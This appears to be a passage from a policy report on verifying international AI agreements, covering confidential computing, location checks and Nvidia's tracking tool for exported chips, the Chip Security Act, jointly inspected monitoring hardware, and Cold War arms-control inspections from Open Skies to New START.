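Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new methods can ease the transparency–security trade-off, because computer code can check private data without storing or passing on anything except the result. Both sides can read the code line by line before it runs, whereas they cannot examine a human inspector's mind in the same way. Harack cites a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the British government's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic ran jointly inspected code on private data without revealing the data to one another.

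The demonstration used confidential computing, a set of chip features that hide data even from the machine's owner. Harack thinks these features are probably good enough for commercial models, but warns against relying on present versions to protect state secrets from a determined effort by China or the United States. The neutral data centre, which does not yet exist, is meant to provide the stronger protection a treaty would need.

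Daley is less hopeful because a rival can combine many individually harmless facts. A series of compliance reports may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of failure may show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine these with satellite images, job advertisements and shipping records to work out when the next model is due. Daley wants each monitoring channel to have "filterability", meaning that the inspected country can confirm what the channel collected, kept and passed on. He accepts that it is still conjecture whether this can be achieved against a hostile state.

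These concerns could reinforce each other. A government that fears spying releases less data, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country then cite this doubt and demand stricter proof, since how much doubt is acceptable is partly a political judgment. Stricter proof requires more access, which increases the first government's fear of spying. Better AI analysis can speed up this cycle because it is useful for both verification and spying.

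Harack's argument is stronger on the contents of models, and Daley's on the other information a country would have to disclose. A pass or a fail conveys at most one bit, so 3,200 verdicts could convey no more than 400 bytes, while a large model may occupy a terabyte. But advance declarations are meant to let the rival know that a large run is coming, and a chip inventory reveals how much computing power a country has. Cryptography can't conceal facts that the parties have agreed to disclose. Harack's methods could therefore do a good deal for a government worried about the theft of its models, but much less for one worried about revealing that it is behind.

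Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on these problems together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum in November, proposes turning broad AI safety goals into specific claims that each side can check. It discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches, and considers how the two countries could develop methods that both trust. Shih, Song and colleagues present this as preparation for later agreements and say that the methods differ in maturity and need further testing with public authorities and industry. Daley also favours joint testing before negotiators take up fixed positions. He points to the international group of scientists who spent two decades developing ideas for monitoring nuclear tests before governments adopted many of them in a treaty, and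 adds that there will be less time to do this for AI.

### Which gaps depend on a country's politics

Several of the remaining problems would be the same whoever governed the two countries. More efficient algorithms, and methods for getting more out of a finished model, reduce the computing needed under any government. Security flaws in chips and the unpredictable operations in training are engineering problems, and the chance that a random sample contains a false record depends only on the size of the sample and the share of records that are false. If both sides could build the recording devices and the neutral data centre and keep them secure, Washington would need to know very little about Chinese politics to confirm that a declared site had run a chatbot.

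Hashes and re-runs cannot reveal hidden sites, so the verifier depends partly on people who know about them. A government that can frighten those people into silence has an advantage in hiding sites. The country's size and its ability to make its own chips also matter, and neither is a feature of its regime.

Access and disclosure depend on politics less predictably. In Daley's loop, any domestic group whose consent the agreement needs has influence, which might include senators in the United States and the security services in China. A government that fears a coup or exposing weakness could also refuse interviews or a full chip inventory, even if every declared chip is doing permitted work. Companies add uncertainty because a verifier that finds an undeclared run must decide whether the government ordered it. Baker and colleagues suggest judging this partly by whether the government reported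 the violation itself. This test will be more convincing where officials can admit a failure without endangering their careers.

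## Location checks on American AI chips

Governments have already clashed once over monitoring built into AI hardware, though the dispute arose from export controls and not a treaty. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors, or hidden means of access, in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for Chinese customers, reducing its performance to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. It published no evidence that the H20 contained a backdoor.

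Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", as Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported, and that hackers would exploit any such feature. A kill switch disables a chip remotely. The denial may well have been true, but Beijing could not easily check it. Nvidia was in effect the prover and the Chinese government the verifier, and Nvidia had to prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors contained no hidden circuit.

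### The Chip Security Act

The calls in Congress centred on the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 to catch smugglers diverting advanced chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version in March 2026 by 42 votes to none, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga. The committee's chairman described the purpose as winning an "AI Arms Race" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were reaching China illegally (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

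In June, Huizenga offered a version for the annual defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips sent abroad. Every chip inside the United States would be exempt. The mechanism could be a periodic on-site audit, a statement from a trusted American company that it still controls the chips, or an electronic location check. The department could also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. The text neither directs officials to require kill switches or physical changes to chips nor forbids them, and it provides for later reviews that could lead to stronger mechanisms.

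In November the Act was one of three chip bills being considered for the defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach three chip-export bills to the defence bill, as Faisal reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress had not released the final text by 4 December.

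### How a chip can show where it is

An electronic location check relies on the speed of light. Each chip holds a secret key, and a "landmark" server at a known address sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply over fibre that takes two milliseconds must have come from within about 200 kilometres. Over fibre, a chip smuggled to Shenzhen would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, some 2,600 kilometres away. A radio link, which carries signals about 50% faster, would still need at least 17 milliseconds.

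The owner of a chip can delay its reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than the signal can travel. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is near the server that contacted it, while a slow one may only mean that the network was busy or the cable took an indirect route. One reported estimate puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which corresponds to roughly a third of a millisecond of unexplained delay. That is easily accurate enough to show that a chip is in Malaysia rather than China. A cap on training would also require detecting whether an operator had moved chips from a declared data centre to a hidden one across the same city, which this method could not do. Even telling one Chinese city from another would require landmark servers in or near those cities, and Beijing would have to allow them.

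A smuggler who extracted the key from a chip could use a cheap computer in Malaysia to answer the location checks while the chip ran in China. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip. If repairs and network faults kept 1 percent of honest chips from replying in a given month, 10,000 out of a million would fail to reply, and someone would have to visit or telephone to tell them apart from smuggled ones. Location checks also don't reveal who is using a chip, so a Chinese company that rents computing in Malaysia would pass every check.

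Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, works partly in this way. In December 2025 the company described it as software that customers could choose to install on systems with its AI chips, which are graphics processing units (GPUs), according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. The tool estimates location from data about the servers and from signal delays, and it covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes's *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is under 3 percent of the number Nvidia shipped to data centres in 2023 alone.

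On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the results will support audits by the Commerce Department. Udinmwen's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026) reports that Nvidia will also send people to check sites in person. The visits matter because whoever controls a server can tamper with the software on it.

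### Why Beijing objected

China's complaint has at least three plausible explanations, and only one has much to do with its form of government. A party-state that censors information at home might not want foreigners to know where its computing is, because location records would show which cities and companies have the chips, and perhaps which of them work with the armed forces. But the regulator's stated complaint was about foreigners locating chips and switching them off. That statement is weak evidence of China's motive, since a government can hide one motive behind another.

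Fear of foreign control explains the complaint without reference to the party. Democracies have the same fear, even of their allies. In March 2025, politicians in Denmark and Germany publicly worried that Washington could disable the F-35 fighters their countries had bought, and the American office that runs the programme had to deny that a kill switch existed. Later events gave Beijing more reason for concern. Within 16 months of the summons, tracking had gone from a proposal in Congress to a condition that Nvidia imposed on some foreign customers. Nvidia had still kept to its denial, since Mujtaba reported in *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* that the tracking service had no kill switch.

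Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, plans a bill that would go further by requiring a licence to operate an advanced chip, according to Newsroom America. A system would verify the licence before the chip could connect, so a government able to withhold the licence could stop the chip. Foster also said that Nvidia's representatives had privately called the Act's tracking measures feasible but had put nothing in writing. Nvidia's industry association had publicly called the measures "potentially infeasible". If Foster is right, a foreign government would have been unwise to rely on the industry's public statements about what its chips could be made to do.

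The timing also suggests bargaining. The summons came about two weeks after Nvidia announced that Washington would let it resume H20 sales, and two days after American and Chinese officials finished a round of trade talks in Stockholm. Over the following weeks, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip. This helped Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei and gave Beijing pressure it could ease later in return for a concession. A sincere security worry would also explain the guidance, especially since it reportedly focused on government and security-related uses.

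The three motives probably reinforced one another, and the episode is poor evidence for any theory that depends on regime type. Suppose a democracy in China's position would have objected 90 percent of the time and a one-party state 95 percent of the time. China's objection would then favour the regime explanation by a ratio of only 1.06 to 1. These figures are guesses, but it is hard to think of a major power that would welcome a rival's tracking device in its data centres when the device exists to enforce a ban on that power. Whoever governs a country that depends on smuggled chips, its companies also benefit when nobody can trace those chips.

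The difference in regime type is easier to see in how the two governments acted. The Chinese regulator could summon a company and discourage purchases without publishing its evidence. In Washington, committees voted in public, industry lobbied against the bill, and a congressman disclosed what Nvidia had said in private. This openness did not reassure the Chinese government, whose regulator built its case largely from Americans' public statements about features they hoped to add.

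### The American treatment of Huawei

The United States had already acted on the same fear. In 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying telecoms equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and in 2022 the Federal Communications Commission stopped authorising new models from either. Congress has provided nearly $5 billion to help small telephone and internet companies remove their Chinese equipment. Much of the American case against Huawei rested on what the company could be made to do in future, not on proof that it had planted backdoors. The same is true of China's case against the H20.

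American officials did give a reason that depends on regime type. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support state intelligence work, and the officials doubted that a Chinese company could refuse a demand for such help or defeat it in an independent court. American companies can at least challenge such demands, as Apple did in 2016 when it openly fought an order to help the FBI unlock an iPhone. On this argument, the same chip would be safer to buy from a company in a democracy.

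The history of Crypto AG weakens that argument. Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought it in 1970 and rigged many of its machines so the agencies could read customers' messages. For decades, courts and a free press did not protect those customers, because almost nobody who could have complained knew about the arrangement. Legal limits on a democratic government protect its own citizens and companies better than they protect a foreign rival. China therefore had reason to distrust American hardware even if it understood American politics correctly.

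Britain inspected Huawei's equipment for years before banning it from 5G networks. From 2010 a centre in Banbury, which Huawei paid for and British officials oversaw, examined the company's equipment and software. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported that it could give only limited assurance, because the engineering was poor and the centre could not generally confirm that the code it had inspected was the code running in British networks. British officials said they did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. In 2020 the government ordered Huawei's equipment out of 5G networks by the end of 2027, after new American sanctions forced the company to change its chip suppliers, which made its future products even harder to vouch for. Inspection helped the buyer find real problems, but it was not enough to make a rival's product trusted.

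### Hardware that both sides could inspect

A treaty would change the purpose of the checks. Under export controls, they show whether a chip has left an approved place. The American government chooses the places, reads the results and applies none of the rules at home. By accepting the checks, China gains only access to chips that Washington could withhold again. Under a treaty that capped training, each side would accept checks because the other did too, and the checks would have to measure computing as well as location.

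The best-known design for that purpose is FlexHEG, which James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and colleagues set out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). It adds a second processor beside the AI chip and seals both in an enclosure that reveals or resists tampering. The second processor monitors whether the AI chip's work follows agreed rules, such as a limit on the operations in one training run. It can report compliance without disclosing the model or the data, and it can block work that breaks the rules. The design would be open so that engineers from any country could study it, and the rules would be updatable.

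A device that can block work contains something close to a kill switch. Joint design would leave the switch in place but could settle who controls it. If every update needed a cryptographic signature from both governments, Washington could not change the rules alone to shut down Chinese data centres. But either government could also veto a lower limit when better algorithms made the old one too high.

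An open design also does not prove that a factory built the device as drawn. The most advanced AI chips come mainly from one company, TSMC in Taiwan, and neither Beijing nor Washington could watch every step. Each side could pick finished devices at random and take them apart. If someone had altered one device in every hundred, inspectors who examined 300 would find at least one altered device about 95 percent of the time. If someone had altered only ten in 100,000, the chance would fall to 3 percent. Random sampling therefore protects well against a plot to disable a country's computing, which would require many altered devices, but poorly against spying on a single laboratory.

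Even a careful examination can miss an alteration. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed that a manufacturer could weaken a chip's random-number generator by changing the electrical properties of a few transistors, without altering any visible wiring. Another team later detected such changes with an electron microscope, but this takes far more work than an ordinary inspection. This is a reason to keep the monitoring device separate from the AI chip, since a separate device could use a simpler processor made with older technology, which would be easier to check and which China could make copies of itself.

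Nuclear engineers have dealt with a similar problem. Between 1996 and 2002, American, Russian and IAEA specialists developed detectors that could confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without revealing secret details of the measurement. The detectors had to convince the plutonium's owner that they leaked nothing and the inspector that they were not rigged to give a false confirmation. The specialists built working prototypes, but the governments never put them into use.

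FlexHEG would leave other gaps, including chips already sold without it and new ones that a government made in secret. A government that owned the devices would also keep them in its own buildings, where it could spend years trying to break the seals with a state's equipment. Nobody has shown that an enclosure can survive that. A government with few chips would still have reason to hide the number.

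Joint hardware would make a refusal more informative. If China rejected a device that its own engineers had helped design, that applied equally to American data centres and that no foreign government could control alone, fear of foreign control would explain much less of the refusal, and secrecy and weakness would explain more. The United States would face the same test, and its record gives little reason to expect that it would readily agree. Congress has paid to remove Chinese equipment from rural telephone networks, and it would have to accept a device partly designed in China inside the country's most valuable data centres.

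## The Soviet Union and foreign inspectors, 1955 to 1987

In 1955 the Soviet leadership refused to let American aircraft photograph its territory. By 1988 it was letting American inspectors live beside one of its missile factories. The Communist Party ruled throughout, so regime type stayed roughly constant while the policy on inspectors changed. The rival explanations are the country's military strength, its leaders, its finances and how much foreigners could already see, all of which changed over those years.

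### Open Skies

At the Geneva summit on 21 July 1955, Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange military information and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory from the air. At the buffet afterwards, he explained the idea to Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader. Bohlen (1955), the American note-taker, described the reaction as "100 percent negative" in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*. Khrushchev said the flights would only let each side's intelligence services confirm the fragments of information they already had, and would leave the weapons where they were. Time reported that the party newspaper, Pravda, denounced the plan as "spying".

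Khrushchev's son Sergei later wrote that his father did not object to the idea itself but feared that the Americans would discover how much weaker the Soviet Union was and might then strike first (Khrushchev 1999). He said his father opposed later inspections for the same reason. By Sergei's figures, the Soviet Union had 426 nuclear warheads in 1956 and the United States had 10.8 times as many, or about 4,600. Khrushchev hid the gap by bluffing. On a visit to England in April 1956, he asked his hosts whether they knew how many warheads it would take to destroy their island, and cheerfully added that he had lots of them. A son's memoir written four decades later is weak evidence of motive, but regular aerial photography would have made such a bluff hard to keep up.

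Communist doctrine did not rule out foreign inspection. Two months before the Geneva summit, the Soviet Union had proposed placing international observers at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields to warn of a surprise attack. In 1959 it signed the Antarctic Treaty, which lets each party inspect the others' bases there. Coe and Vaynman take this as a sign that the Soviet Union did not refuse inspection elsewhere out of principle or unfamiliarity, since inspectors in Antarctica could learn nothing about Soviet forces at home.

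Eisenhower still got some of the photographs he wanted from American U-2 spy planes, which flew over the Soviet Union from July 1956 until Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960.

### Three inspections or seven

By 1960 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. In August 1960 Moscow offered to allow three visits a year, against an American suggestion of 20, according to Time's *world test ban chronology*. In November 1961 Moscow withdrew the offer, saying that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies".

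The American figure followed a rule of thumb that Arthur Dean (1963), the chief American negotiator, set out in *Telegram 3127 from New York*. The United States wanted one inspection for every five seismic events it could not identify. Soviet scientists estimated that there were no more than 60 such events a year, which gave 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were more, and the request would have risen to 20 if there were 100. In November 1962 Dean told Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, that research on detection might reduce the number of inspections to between eight and ten, but Kuznetsov held to two or three.

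In December, however, Khrushchev wrote to John F. Kennedy to accept what he took to be an American offer of two to four inspections. Kennedy (1963) replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that Dean had made no such offer. He promised to accept any reasonable precaution against spying while inspectors travelled to a site. He wrote of Khrushchev's difficulty with inspection, "I am not sure that I fully understand why this should be so". Khrushchev answered that inspections were unnecessary and that he had agreed to two or three only to get a treaty.

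Washington lowered its demand to seven visits a year in February 1963, and the bargaining stalled there. How much the four extra visits would have helped depends on how a government would have cheated. Suppose 60 unidentified events occur in a year, one of them is a secret test, and inspectors choose at random. They would find the test 5 percent of the time with three visits and about 12 percent with seven. If five of the 60 are tests, the chance of finding at least one is 23 percent with three visits and 47 percent with seven. Real inspectors would do better by going to the most suspicious events first. But Dean also pointed out that a quota of two or three would amount to one, because a government would always want to keep a visit in reserve.

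Daley describes both numbers as political judgments about how much doubt to accept. Dean's rule gives the American number a little more technical basis than Daley's description suggests, although nothing in seismology required one visit for every five events.

A secret 1963 paper prepared for the US arms control agency, which Coe and Vaynman found in the archives, gave two reasons for the Soviet refusal. It put first the military fear that visits might show the Americans what to target, and second the leadership's objection to any authority on Soviet soil that it did not control and that existed to restrict what the government could do. A one-party state has more reason than most to object to such an authority, so this is some evidence for an effect of regime type. Khrushchev's public arguments drew on both motives. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII*,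 he said that more than three inspections would amount to spying and that the proposed controls would subject Soviet defence "to the will of a third party".

On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three on-site inspections a year, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*. The treaty that the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed in August banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where no inspections were necessary, and left underground testing legal. Averell Harriman, who negotiated it for the United States, suspected that Khrushchev mainly wanted to isolate China.

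### Counting from orbit

SALT I, the first agreement to limit the two countries' long-range missiles, followed in 1972 without any inspectors. By then satellites could photograph the whole Soviet Union. Analysts could count silos and submarines in the photographs but not the missiles themselves, so, as Coe and Vaynman explain, negotiators limited launchers instead. Each government also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them. Seventeen years after Geneva, Moscow had accepted a permanent form of the photography it once called spying. It also had less to hide, since it had roughly caught up in long-range missiles.

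This solution stopped working when missiles became mobile. The Soviet SS-20, which could reach targets across Western Europe, travelled on a vehicle that its crew could move at night. Any treaty limiting such missiles would need on-site inspectors.

### The change at Stockholm

Moscow first gave way on foreign inspection in talks about armies. In January 1984, 35 states opened a conference in Stockholm on reducing the risk of war in Europe, and within a week NATO had proposed on-site inspection of military exercises. Inspection became the most contentious issue of the conference, according to *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference* (Hotta, 2021), a study of the Soviet side of the talks.

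The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, discussed inspection in August 1986. By the account that Coe and Vaynman cite, Oleg Grinevsky, a Soviet negotiator, argued that inspections would teach the Soviet Union something useful about American forces. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, had helped to draft Mikhail Gorbachev's plan that January to abolish nuclear weapons, but he objected that foreign inspectors would find the Soviet divisions in Europe weak and disorganised and "see all that shame". The political members outvoted him, and at the end of the month he went to Stockholm himself to announce that Moscow would accept inspection, as the Los Angeles Times' *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks* reported.

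The agreement gave every participant the right to send up to four inspectors, by land or air, to an area where it suspected an undeclared exercise. They could enter the country within 36 hours of the request and stay in the area for 48. Under the text in the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986), a dispute over the reasons for a request could not delay the visit. Military installations, ships, vehicles and aircraft were off limits, and no state had to accept more than three inspections a year, which was also Khrushchev's figure in 1960. The important difference was that the host could not refuse an inspection within the Stockholm quota, whereas Kuznetsov's two or three visits in 1962 were to be by invitation. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* called it the first time Moscow had accepted automatic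 inspection of conventional forces deep inside its territory.

### Inspectors at the missile factory

Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned the two countries' land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and allowed five types of inspection. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of these missiles.

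| Type of inspection | Purpose | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Check the declared numbers of missiles and launchers | One round in the summer of 1988 |
| Elimination | Watch the destruction of missiles | At each elimination |
| Closeout | Confirm that a site had stopped banned activity | Once for each site |
| Short-notice | Look for banned missiles at declared and former sites | 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five, then 10 a year for five |
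| Portal monitoring | Check what left one factory on each side | Continuously, for up to 13 years |

The United States and the Soviet Union could each make up to 185 short-notice visits over the life of the inspection system and keep as many as 30 inspectors at the gate of a factory in the other country. The American inspectors lived at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow, and the Soviet inspectors at Magna, Utah.

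Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 and was still making the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two looked much alike in their canisters, and their first stages were the same. Opening every canister would have shown which missile was inside, but it would also have shown the Americans far more about the SS-25 than the Soviet government would accept. The second stages differed in size, so the negotiators settled on an X-ray device at the gate that measured the second stage through the closed canister and revealed little else. According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet officials remained so wary of the device that they later accused the Americans of collecting images a few centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

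At times the Soviet negotiators asked for more inspection than the Americans did. Yuli Vorontsov, who led the Soviet team, said that the American plan would let inspectors go only as far as the factory gates, while the Soviet plan would let them inside. Coe and Vaynman think that some of these offers were bluffs, but papers kept by Vitalii Kataev, a senior Soviet arms adviser, suggest that officials had seriously considered inspections of missile plants by the autumn of 1986.

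### Washington's second thoughts

American negotiators opened the missile talks in the early 1980s by demanding inspection "anytime, anywhere", at any site that might have a part in making missiles. As Soviet acceptance became more likely, American officials began to consider what Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth aircraft, advanced radar and industrial methods in the United States. Critics inside the government called the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because Soviet inspectors could have demanded to see the Kellogg's factory that made the cereal. The CIA recommended dropping on-site inspection altogether. In the final weeks, after the limits on missiles had been settled, the most contentious remaining issues included which American sites to exempt from inspection. Major General William Burns, the director of the arms control agency, told Congress in 1988 that unlimited inspection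 "unnecessarily places at risk U.S. national security interests".

In 1964, while American diplomats publicly demanded inspection of Soviet missiles, officials in Washington privately concluded that letting Soviet inspectors into American missile plants would not serve the national interest. Coe and Vaynman report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe for itself, confident that Moscow would refuse and take the blame. According to the U.S. Department of State, Kennedy considered backing a British test-ban plan in 1962 partly because he expected the Soviet Union to reject it.

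When a democracy expects the other side to refuse inspections, its enthusiasm for them is therefore poor evidence that it would accept them itself. Khrushchev feared inspection in 1955 because he wanted to hide a weakness, while the Americans feared it in 1987 because they wanted to protect a technical lead. Under an AI agreement, the United States would have the same reason as in 1987 to keep Chinese inspectors away from its laboratories.

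### Why Moscow changed its answer

The Soviet Union held its first competitive national elections in March 1989, and the Communist Party kept its legal monopoly on power until 1990. Democratisation therefore came too late to explain the decisions to accept foreign inspectors in 1986 and 1987. Regime type may still help to explain why the Soviet Union refused them for so long. The CIA noted in 1951 that, because the Soviet system was so closed, the United States would gain more than the Soviet Union from the incidental information that inspectors picked up.

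Economic strain fits the timing better. Western estimates put Soviet military spending at 11 to 13 percent of national output in the late 1970s and 15 to 17 percent a decade later, and the price of oil, a leading export, roughly halved in early 1986. But strain more readily explains why a government would want fewer weapons than why it would admit inspectors. Khrushchev was also desperate for money in the 1950s, and his son Sergei describes him cutting the navy and the bomber force to pay for housing and farming. Shortage then made secrecy more valuable, because bluffing cost less than building weapons.

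Satellites had made secrecy less valuable by the 1980s. American analysts already knew where the bases and factories were, so an inspector added less to their knowledge than a U-2 pilot had in 1956. The Soviet Union also had thousands of warheads that could survive a first strike, so evidence that its divisions in Germany were badly run was unlikely to prompt an attack. Both changes made openness less risky, but they were in place by the mid-1970s and did not persuade Moscow, which went on refusing inspection of its forces for another ten years.

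That leaves the new leadership. Gorbachev took power in March 1985 and soon replaced the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, with Eduard Shevardnadze. According to the memoirs and Politburo accounts that Coe and Vaynman use, the politicians came to believe that the armed forces resisted inspection mostly to hide waste and incompetence. Shevardnadze later called the resistance "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". Inspectors who embarrassed the generals could help Gorbachev, who was trying to gain control of the military and its industries. In May 1987 a West German teenager landed a small plane beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the humiliation to dismiss the defence minister.

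This account comes largely from the winners of the argument, who had reason to portray their opponents as men with something to hide. The change also began shortly before Gorbachev took power. In February 1985, under his predecessor, Moscow signed an agreement opening some civilian nuclear plants to the IAEA. Still, the new leadership explains the timing of the decision on military inspection better than the other explanations do. The idea that rulers refuse inspectors because they fear for their own position also needs refining, since exposure threatened some powerful people in Moscow much more than others, and those it threatened least had just taken charge. A Chinese leader might likewise accept inspections that the army or a state company opposed, without any move towards democracy.

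### Doubt as a reason to sign

Washington was willing to sign a treaty with a government it had long expected to cheat. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that doubt about the other side's politics made the treaty possible. A government that is sure its rival will cheat sees no point in an agreement, but a new leader in the rival state gives it reason to be less sure. The rival may still be hostile, but cooperation is now likely enough to justify a treaty, provided that monitoring limits the damage if cooperation fails. Vaynman calls this "risking". When doubt arises between governments that already trust each other, they "hedge" by turning informal understandings into written agreements with light monitoring.

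Suppose a government gains 1 from a treaty if its rival complies, loses 3 if the rival cheats unnoticed, and gets 0 without a treaty. Suppose also that intensive monitoring reduces the treaty's value by 0.3, through expense and exposed secrets, but catches 90 percent of cheating in time to prevent the loss.

| Chance that the rival will comply | Treaty without monitoring | Treaty with intensive monitoring | Best choice |
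|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | −2.6 | −0.47 | No treaty |
| 50 percent | −1.0 | 0.05 | Treaty with monitoring |
| 90 percent | 0.6 | 0.57 | Treaty without monitoring |

In this example the government only has to move from confident distrust of its rival to real uncertainty, without coming to trust it. The table also shows that monitoring alone is not always enough, since the same inspection system leaves the government worse off at 10 percent and slightly better off at 50.

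Vaynman's best evidence is a meeting of Reagan's senior officials in Miami on 10 September 1987 to discuss the unfinished treaty. Verification headed their list, and they argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really intended to cooperate. The doctoral version of *Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman 2014) traces the same uncertainty among American policymakers through the negotiations, and also reports statistical support from agreements going back to 1816.

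The argument explains Washington's choice better than Moscow's. Vaynman shows that Gorbachev's advisers were studying American politics in December 1986, when Reagan was struggling with the Iran–Contra scandal and his party had just lost the Senate. But Moscow had accepted inspection at Stockholm before the scandal broke or Americans voted, so neither event can have caused the Soviet change. A new leader is not enough to produce such a change either. Leonid Brezhnev, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko all died in office between November 1982 and March 1985, and the missile talks collapsed in the middle of that period. Vaynman could reply that Andropov and Chernenko gave Washington little reason to expect a new policy. In that case, the direction a new leader takes matters as well as the turnover.

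Coe and Vaynman's explanation, that better-designed inspections had become less dangerous, is compatible with this one. The X-ray device and the limits on access reduced the harm from monitoring, while Gorbachev raised the chance that a treaty would work. In the example, if the harm from monitoring were 0.4 instead of 0.3, the treaty would fail even if that chance were 50 percent.

### When the access ended

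INF inspections ended on schedule in 2001, but those under the 2010 New START treaty stopped early. That treaty allowed each side 18 visits a year, some of which let inspectors choose a missile and count the warheads on it, which no satellite could do. The two governments suspended visits in March 2020 because of the pandemic, after 328 inspections. When Washington tried to resume them in August 2022, during the war in Ukraine, Russia closed its bases to inspectors. It said that Western sanctions and travel restrictions prevented its own inspectors from working in the United States. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, but promised to stay within the treaty's numerical limits. The United States withheld its own data in response. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 and no agreement replaced it.

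Russia was an autocracy by V-Dem's measure both when it admitted the inspectors, with Putin as prime minister, and when it kept them out, with Putin as president. Its relationship with Washington had changed much more than its form of government. The United States could still count Russian silos and submarines by satellite after 2022, but estimates of the warheads on each missile became less certain every year.

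Inspectors would lose access more abruptly under an AI agreement. If a government expelled them and disconnected the recorders at its data centres, its rival would have only old hashes, an increasingly outdated chip count and satellite images of buildings. A large enough cluster could then exceed the illustrative training cap within three months, whereas putting extra warheads on a whole missile force takes many months at least.

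## South Africa, Libya and Kazakhstan accept full nuclear inspection

The inspections that Moscow accepted in 1987 covered only one class of Soviet missile. South Africa, Libya and Kazakhstan each gave up nuclear weapons, or the attempt to build them, and agreed to open their whole nuclear programme to inspectors. All three did so under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Its members, apart from five recognised nuclear powers, renounce nuclear weapons and let the IAEA check their nuclear material.

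| | South Africa | Libya | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it had | Six complete bombs and the core of a seventh | Centrifuge parts and imported uranium, but no bomb | About 1,400 Soviet strategic warheads and 581 kg of highly enriched uranium |
| Who ruled | F. W. de Klerk, under a constitution that gave the black majority no vote | Muammar Gaddafi, in power since 1969 | Nursultan Nazarbayev, the last Soviet-era leader |
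| When it gave them up | 1989 to 1991 | December 2003 | 1992 to 1995 |
| Politics afterwards | Majority rule from 1994 | No change until the revolt of 2011 | More autocratic |

### Six bombs and a secret

South Africa enriched uranium at Pelindaba, near Pretoria, to 80 percent or more uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosion. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) dates the prime minister's approval of a limited weapons programme to 1974 and the completion of the first device to 1979. Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee that later dismantled the bombs, writes that the government never planned to use them in battle. It would neither confirm nor deny that it had them. If an enemy threatened South African territory, the government planned to tell Washington about the bombs privately, hoping the United States would come to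 its aid. If that failed, it would announce the bombs or test one.

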